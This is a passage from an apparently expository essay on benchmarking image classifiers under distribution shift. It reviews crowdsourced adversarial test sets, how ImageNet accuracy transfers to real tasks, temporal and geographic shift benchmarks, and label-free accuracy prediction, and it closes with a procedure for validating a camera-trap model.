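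The habit persists even where the test sets are a poor match for the models. Ponnock's networks distinguish only 100 of ImageNet's classes, of which ImageNet-A covers 15 and ImageNet-R covers 19. If ImageNet-A's classes were equally large, about 560 of its 7,500 photographs would be usable, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

Researchers have a good reason to keep using the four old sets, because many of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared already had published results on them. Anyone who introduces a fifth set has to run all the older methods on it before readers can compare them with a new method. The first researcher to adopt a dataset does most of this work, and later ones can reuse the results. A working suite that ran every registered model on every new test would have removed much of the work, so the unfinished merge matters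 for more than the loss of a convenient package.

### CATS4ML: ten people hunting for mistakes

Contributors can find individual pictures instead of building whole datasets, as they did in Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning). *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge, which used Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures whose labels come mostly from a machine. Participants looked through pictures that carried one of 23 labels, such as "bird", "muffin", "nurse" or "funeral", and submitted those they thought the machine had mislabelled.

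The challenge ran online from January to April 2021 and attracted ten people, two from industry and eight from academia, according to *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), an earlier paper on its policy lessons. They submitted more than 14,000 picture-label pairs, of which 10,668 remained after the organisers removed invalid entries and duplicates. About 26% of the remaining pairs were for "bird", because participants could choose which labels to work on.

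The organisers then had to find out whether the machine was really wrong:

1. For every pair, 19 paid raters in the United States, India and Canada judged whether the label applied.
2. Two members of the research team examined a sample and drew up seven categories of model error.
3. For 8,326 pairs on which models disagreed with people, or people with each other, 14 more raters judged whether a model's answer was right.
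4. A label counted as clearly right or clearly wrong if at least 66% of the raters agreed.

The raters clearly accepted the label for 40.3% of the pairs and clearly rejected it for 21.2%, while the other 38.5% remained ambiguous. Sometimes the picture caused the ambiguity, but people also disagreed about what a label covers, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. ImageNet-R settled that question in advance by counting painted and embroidered birds as birds.

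Parrish and colleagues ran six image classifiers on the 6,564 pairs with a clear answer. At least one classifier was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710, or 10.8%. The most common cause was confusion between similar things, such as a bat labelled "bird". The six classifiers were variants of one architecture, developed between 2015 and 2022, so the 710 pairs may reflect weaknesses that those variants share.

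Only ten people searched for difficult pictures, but the two rounds of rating took more than 300,000 judgements from 97 raters. Of the 10,668 unique submissions, just 710 (6.7%) were clear to people but misclassified by all six models. Organisers of a similar search should therefore budget mainly for checking. They should also expect the result to reflect the tastes of a few active participants, unless they limit how many pictures each person can submit for one label.

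(In an earlier abstract on the challenge, Paritosh (2021), in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, names version 6 of Open Images as the source. Parrish and colleagues name version 4, so anyone who reuses the data should match pictures by their identifiers instead of relying on the version number.)

### Dynabench: writing examples against a live model

CATS4ML's participants searched a fixed collection and learned later whether they had succeeded. On Dynabench, a website that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced for language models, a person writes an example, such as a sarcastic film review, and sees the model's prediction within moments. If the model is wrong, other people check whether the writer's own answer is right. Once there are enough examples, researchers can train a stronger model on them and use it in the next round.

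The platform opened with four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, recognising the sentiment of a text and detecting hate speech. Contributors included volunteers, crowd workers and trained analysts. The researchers hired the analysts for the hate speech task because hate speech is hard to judge.

The sentence task was based on an earlier dataset collected in the same way over three rounds. Models that scored above 90% on the standard tests for this task could not exceed 50% on the earlier dataset's second and third rounds. People also found it increasingly hard to fool the models. In later rounds, fewer than one in ten examples from crowd workers produced a confirmed mistake.

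Kiela and colleagues propose using this success rate to measure the model, since a better model should be harder to fool. Success rates are comparable only if the people trying to fool the models are equally skilled. The team expected expert linguists to fool models far more often than crowd workers do, so a model could appear to improve only because the experts had left. The instructions also mattered in the sentiment task, where workers who edited a real review produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch.

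Writing examples to fool one model repeats the bias of ImageNet-A, so the researchers used two models with different architectures for the fourth round of the sentence task. The examples are also deliberately unusual. Kiela and colleagues defend this by arguing that the worst case matters most for critical systems, but it means that users can't infer from the error rate how often ordinary inputs will cause mistakes.

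A second system, *Dynatask* (2022), made the Dynabench platform easier to extend. Other researchers can use this open-source software to set up their own Dynabench tasks, choose the metrics and evaluate models in one place. It also supports revising a test when models have mastered the original version, which the workshop's call did not provide for.

For image classifiers, the same approach would need people to find or take pictures instead of writing sentences. Someone could photograph a chair, see the model's prediction, turn the chair over and try again. The pictures would still need independent checks, and a photographer who sees every prediction would soon learn the weaknesses of that one model.

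### BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam

Larger projects have recruited hundreds of contributors, also mainly for language models. Google researchers organised BIG-bench and collected its tasks through pull requests, which are public proposals to change a code repository. Contributors submitted tasks in a prescribed format, reviewers discussed them publicly, and contributors whose tasks were accepted became co-authors of the paper. The version published in 2022 had 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions.

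BIG-bench offered much the same main reward as the workshop, but contributors had to submit code in the suite's own format. Review was open, so reviewers could see who had proposed a task, and anyone could read the reviewers' objections.

BIG-bench's tasks were public, so developers' web scrapers could collect them as training data. The organisers put a unique string in the task files to help developers filter them out. OpenAI still reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results.

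Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asked experts for difficult questions with short, checkable answers. The organisers offered co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions, some of which include a picture.

A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. The models tested at launch in January 2025 scored below 10%, partly because the questions had been selected for being ones that models failed. Later models have scored several times higher.

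Such a filter raises the share of wrong answers, as happens with photographs chosen because a model got them wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Large prizes attract experts, but they also reward contributors whose questions seem hard only because the supplied answer is wrong, and few reviewers can check answers to highly specialised questions.

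### Who contributes, who maintains the test and who can see the data

The projects differ in how much they ask of each contributor and in what happens after the contribution.

| Project | Contributors and their work | Main reward | Upkeep | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift Happens | Research groups build datasets or metrics | Talk, promised co-authorship and citations | Organisers and authors; merging unfinished in August 2025 | Public |
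| CATS4ML | Ten participants find pictures | Success in a competition | Google hosts a fixed dataset | Public |
| Dynabench | Volunteers, crowd workers and experts write examples | Pay for hired workers | A platform team; new rounds replace old ones | Public after collection |
| BIG-bench | Researchers write tasks | Co-authorship | Google hosts the repository | Public, with a marker for filtering |
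| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts write questions | Prizes and co-authorship | Two organisations | Public, with a private set held back |

Small contributions are easier to recruit but leave more work for the organisers. A person can submit a picture to CATS4ML in a minute, but the organisers then have to arrange dozens of judgements about it. A group that contributes a complete dataset has usually checked its own labels, but its code may depend on software that changes every year. With twelve such datasets, someone has to repair the code for each, replace dead download links and publish corrections when users find wrong labels.

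None of the workshop's rewards are for maintenance, because repairing an old test rarely leads to a new paper. The organisers of a suite can at least say in advance who will maintain it. *Shifts* (2021) is a collection of weather, translation and driving data whose follow-up challenge was presented at the workshop. Its documentation names Yandex Research as the maintainer, with support from the company teams that work on each subject. Users can report problems on GitHub or write to the first author. Naming a maintainer tells users whom to ask, although the maintainer can still lose interest or funding.

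Maintainers who keep test data private must also keep evaluating new models, because only people who hold the images can do so. Anyone can download and use a public dataset, even after its creators have moved on. A suite run by volunteers may therefore do better to publish most of its images and keep a small private sample to check whether scores on the public part have become inflated.

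## Checking scores against performance in real use

Someone who picks a classifier by its accuracy on ImageNet or ObjectNet assumes that a higher score means fewer mistakes on their own pictures. Those pictures may show diseased leaves or the back of an eye, which look little like ImageNet's web photographs. Researchers have tested this assumption by retraining ImageNet models for practical tasks and by running trained models on pictures from new places and later years.

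### ImageNet accuracy and six practical tasks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets, each assembled by experts for a particular application. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, starting from the ImageNet weights and continuing training on labelled pictures from each task. Because poor training settings can make a good network score badly, they tried 60 combinations of settings and kept the best result for each network.

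The table shows three of the networks, with their ImageNet accuracies in brackets and all task scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the slope of a line fitted to the 14 networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task per point gained on ImageNet.

| Task | Measure | VGG-16 (73.4%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (82.5%) | EfficientNet-B4 (83.4%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
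| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Accuracy | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | Weighted kappa | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | Macro F1 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | AUROC | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | Accuracy | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

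On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet corresponded to an improvement of half a point or less. EfficientNet-B4 scores ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet but did worse on four tasks. ConvNeXt-tiny, which has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as EfficientNet-B4, beat VGG-16 on all six. Newer networks can therefore help, but ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which ones would.

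The scores could also have levelled off because the tasks were too easy to leave room for improvement. That is plausible for the satellite images, where most networks exceeded 99%, but it doesn't explain the eye disease results. Fang and colleagues used larger images, more training data and more varied alterations of the training pictures for the eye disease task, which raised their scores by at least 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A ResNet-50 then reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890. The task came from a public competition, and the winning entry, which combined several models, reached 0.936.

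Fourteen networks are too few to measure a weak trend precisely. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and camera-trap accuracy was 0.17, and if the networks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.40 to 0.64. This is good evidence against a strong relationship, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Networks with different training data may also behave differently. With extra data augmentation, a large CLIP model reached 83.4% on the camera-trap images, about five points above the best ImageNet-trained network.

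These experiments measure how well ImageNet gains transfer to a new task, not how well a finished model copes with a shift. The camera-trap test pictures even came from the same cameras as the training pictures. The results therefore don't contradict the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found between two accuracies on the same task. Someone with their own labelled pictures will usually learn more from a model's accuracy on a held-out part of them than from its ImageNet accuracy.

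### Household objects in different regions

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 trained models on photographs of household objects from around the world. They used GeoDE and DollarStreet, which has 38,000 photographs from homes in 54 countries, and matched the classes of both sets to ImageNet's. For each point gained on ImageNet, accuracy rose 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2, 1.37 on ImageNet-Sketch, 1.46 on ObjectNet and 1.50 on ImageNet-R, but only 0.53 on DollarStreet.

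Part of this difference may come from the labels. If half of the pictures had labels that no ImageNet class fits well, any true improvement would appear only half as large. An ImageNet-trained transformer scored 23.5% on DollarStreet, and retraining only its last layer on other DollarStreet pictures raised this to 76.8%. This suggests that the model could already distinguish many of the objects but had not been trained to match them to DollarStreet's labels.

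The gap between regions is harder to explain in this way. Models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on pictures from Africa. The average gap for ResNets was 14.5 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE, compared with 17.0 and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Richards and colleagues report that the gap on DollarStreet more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. Since the gap for ResNets was already 14.5 points, most of that increase must have happened among models weaker than a typical ResNet. On GeoDE, progress on the standard tests did not predict a smaller gap.

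The gap between two regions can also widen without the model becoming relatively worse for either one. If accuracy rises from 10% to 50% in Europe and from 6% to 30% in Africa, the gap grows from 4 points to 20, although accuracy in Africa is 60% of accuracy in Europe both times. It therefore helps to report both regions' accuracies along with the gap. The 20-point gap is still a problem for a company that wants its product to work equally well everywhere.

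More representative training data seems to help. Retraining the last layer on DollarStreet cut the transformer's gap there from 17.1 points to 5.5, and its gap on GeoDE from 4.9 to 1.6, even though the model had not trained on any GeoDE pictures. Larger models and larger training sets alone did not reduce the gap, and most of the special training methods narrowed it on one dataset but widened it on the other.

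### New cameras in WILDS

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal sets it off. It photographs the same background thousands of times, so a model can learn that deer usually appear in a certain clearing. Beery, Van Horn and Perona found that testing on new pictures from the training cameras greatly overstates accuracy at new locations, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts.

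*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a camera-trap dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, that tests models on pictures from cameras not used in training. It has 203,029 pictures of 182 species from 323 cameras. An ecologist would typically train a model on pictures from existing cameras and then install new ones, so the researchers assigned whole cameras to separate groups for training, choosing training settings, and testing. A random split of the pictures would have put nearly every test background in the training set as well.

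The metric was macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A ResNet-50 scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras.

The drop could also mean that the animals at the new locations were harder to recognise. This is unlikely, because there were many cameras and they were assigned at random. For other datasets, Koh and colleagues checked more directly by training a second model on a mixture of old and new conditions. For the satellite dataset, they tested both models on the same images from later years and scored each by its accuracy in its worst region. The model trained on some later images scored 48.6%, and the one trained only on earlier years scored 32.3%. Since the test images were the same, their difficulty can't explain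 the difference.

Three training methods designed for such shifts barely helped with new cameras:

- CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the mean and covariance of the model's internal features. It scored 32.8.
- Group DRO concentrates on the camera with the highest training loss. It scored 23.9.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier would differ from camera to camera. It scored 15.1.

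CORAL's gain of 1.8 points is small, since scores from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs. On the Camelyon17 dataset, whose test images come from a new hospital, ordinary training scored 93.2% on familiar hospitals and 70.3% on the new one. None of the three methods beat 70.3%, though newer ones may, and results on the new hospital varied by six to eight points between runs.

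### Training on the past and testing on the future

A model can also lose accuracy when it is still used in the same place, because the world changes after its training. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five datasets with dates, trained models on the earlier part of each and tested them on the later part. Two of the datasets contain images. In one, the task is to predict a student's gender from an American school yearbook portrait, with training portraits from 1930 to 1970 and test portraits from then until 2013. In the other, the task is to identify land use in satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2015 and test images from 2016 and 2017.

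The table gives results for ordinary training. All scores are accuracies except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUROC.

| Task | Held-out data from the training period | Later data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
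| Category of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

The mean drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. (The abstract gives an average of 20%, which these figures don't support.)

Performance did not always decline steadily with time. Accuracy on the yearbook portraits was higher for 1991 to 1996 than for 1981 to 1986, perhaps because some older styles had returned. In the worst year, accuracy was 63.1%. A model retrained every year needs a different test, and Yao and colleagues provide one that repeatedly updates the model and scores it on the next few periods.

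None of the 12 alternatives was consistently better than ordinary training. On the yearbook portraits, averaging the network's weights from several points in training raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.3%, but that gain is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training, which was 6.2 points over three runs. On the satellite images, no method beat ordinary training.

WILDS and Wild-Time include only datasets on which performance falls substantially, so their drops are not typical of all real shifts. Koh and colleagues examined several other real shifts, including object recognition in driving scenes from different locations, but left them out of WILDS because performance hardly fell. Someone planning a deployment should therefore measure the drop for their own case rather than assume it will be large.

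### The case for ImageNet-based tests

Tests based on applications have drawbacks too. First, they are narrow. A camera-trap score is weak evidence of how well a model detects melanoma, and even two camera-trap datasets may differ in species and vegetation.

Tests on real-world datasets are also expensive. Clinicians had to grade the eye photographs and agricultural experts had to label the cassava leaves, whereas most people can label everyday objects such as teapots. Every model then needs training for the task. If Fang and colleagues ran their full set of 60 settings for all 19 networks and six datasets, they did 6,840 training runs. In contrast, Richards and colleagues could download most of their 98 models and test them without further training, because those models were already trained to recognize ImageNet's classes.

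ImageNet-based tests are much better for finding general patterns, because with hundreds of models researchers can fit a trend and notice the few models that depart from it. Results from different applications are also hard to compare, because each tends to use its own metric.

I think these are good reasons to keep ImageNet-based tests for research and for shortlisting models, but they don't justify choosing the final model by a one-point lead on ImageNet. Practical datasets may be a better basis for the shortlist. For five of their six datasets, Fang and colleagues found that a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its score on that dataset, even after they accounted for ImageNet accuracy. The exception was the satellite task, where nearly all the networks had almost perfect scores.

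### Predicting accuracy without labels

Many users have thousands of pictures from the place where they will use a model but no labels for them. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from such pictures. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is one of the simplest:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled pictures like its training data. Suppose it gets 800 of 1,000 right.
2. Find the confidence threshold that exactly 800 of these pictures exceed, for example 0.62.
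3. Count the unlabelled pictures from the new site that exceed the same threshold. If 650 of 1,000 do, the predicted accuracy is 65%.

The prediction is too high if the model is more overconfident at the new site than on familiar pictures. Another method, here called Agreement, compares the answers of several models. It assumes that models that agree more often also tend to be more accurate, so it can fail if the models make the same mistakes.

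Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings by predicted score and by true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the models correctly, and −1 means it reversed their order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

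| Test set | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection of photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | Corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual views and rooms | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
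| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

A user without labels could have used ATC to choose a good model for the satellite images. For the new hospital, Agreement would have tended to favour the worse models. No method was effective on iWildCam or on a second camera-trap dataset. The user can't tell from unlabelled images which of these situations applies, so a method's success on corruptions or on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence that it will work on the user's data.

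The user also can't tell from a correct ranking whether the best model is good enough. If three models have true accuracies of 40%, 45% and 50%, and a method predicts 70%, 75% and 80%, the correlation is 1 although every prediction is 30 points too high. A sharp fall in predicted accuracy from one month to the next is still a good reason to label some recent pictures. But a steady prediction is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since a model can be wrong with high confidence about a whole group. Yu and colleagues give the example of models that had learned to associate blond hair with women and classified blond men as not blond with high confidence.

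### Field evidence from 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that newer models still need tests that match the application. It compares 16 pretrained models for satellite images on nine datasets. The models' ranking on clean images with full training data did not hold when the images changed or when less training data was available. Calibration on clean images also did not reliably predict calibration under a shift, and the models became overconfident, which would make a method like ATC less accurate. These were deliberate stress tests, so they don't show how often such failures happen in real use.

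*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) tested models on real robots that navigate by camera and found that a more complex design did not guarantee robustness. On snowy ground, the model GNM came closest to its goal, while two others, ViNT and NoMaD, sometimes stopped early because they wrongly detected that they had reached theirs. Navigation differs from naming objects, but a test on single pictures would miss this kind of failure.

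Camera-trap models vary widely in how well they perform at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, cites two older results. A model trained on American pictures was 81.8% accurate on Canadian pictures of the same species, and another model was 90% accurate on pictures from 227 camera stations in Gabon that the researchers had kept out of training. Neither accuracy is comparable with the macro F1 of 31.0 on iWildCam.

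Testing on new sites may also be the wrong focus for some users. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual emphasis on generalising to other sites differs from what ecologists need, and organises its evaluation around the life of a deployment. If a reserve keeps its cameras in the same places for ten years, a model may legitimately learn their backgrounds. The relevant test would be to train it on images from each camera's first months and evaluate it on images from later seasons.

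*DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, 2026) shows how to design a model and its tests around expected changes. An earlier version for African forests recognised 35 classes and worked mainly at ground level in dense forest. Users also placed cameras in trees, at open riverbanks and near farms, where they recorded tree-dwelling monkeys, water animals and livestock. The new version has 64 classes, and its tests include three sets of Ugandan videos, kept out of training, that cover these conditions. Accuracy stayed the same or improved despite the added classes. The model identified 29 animal groups in the forest videos, up from 22, and 9 at riverbanks, up from 4.

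### A procedure for choosing and confirming a test

Suppose a conservation group wants to install 20 cameras in a new reserve and needs a model to sort the pictures.

1. **Name the deployment.** The group should write down which species matter, who will act on the results and which mistakes are costly. If it mainly wants to find rare animals, it should look at recall for each of them and not at average accuracy. It should also decide whether it can label local pictures for retraining, because a model that adapts well may then be preferable to one that works best unchanged.

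2. **List the expected changes.** Compared with the model's training data, the reserve may have different vegetation, more pictures taken at night, fog in winter, cattle from nearby farms and a species the model doesn't know. Paintings and tattoos are not on the list, so ImageNet-R is of little use here.

3. **Choose tests that match.** For new locations, the group needs a dataset that keeps whole cameras out of training. For changes over the year, it needs one that trains on earlier months and tests on later ones. Simulated fog can stand in for real fog until winter comes, and pictures of animals outside the class list can show whether the model's confidence drops. The results should narrow the choice to two or three models.

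4. **Confirm on a small labelled sample from the site.** The group should choose pictures at random from every camera, by day and by night, and have people label them without seeing the models' answers. With 400 independent pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points. But pictures from one camera resemble each other. If the group takes 20 from each camera and the results within a camera have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is worth only about 138 independent pictures, and the margin grows to about 7 points. More cameras or more widely spaced dates then help more than extra pictures from the same afternoon.

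Running the shortlisted models on the same sample makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models differ on 40 of 400 independent pictures, with the first right on 28 of these and the second on 12. The first leads by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin would be about 5.5 points if each model had classified its own 400 pictures. A random sample may contain only two or three pictures of a rare species, so the group should collect extra examples and report them separately. It should also label a new sample when the season changes or someone moves the cameras.
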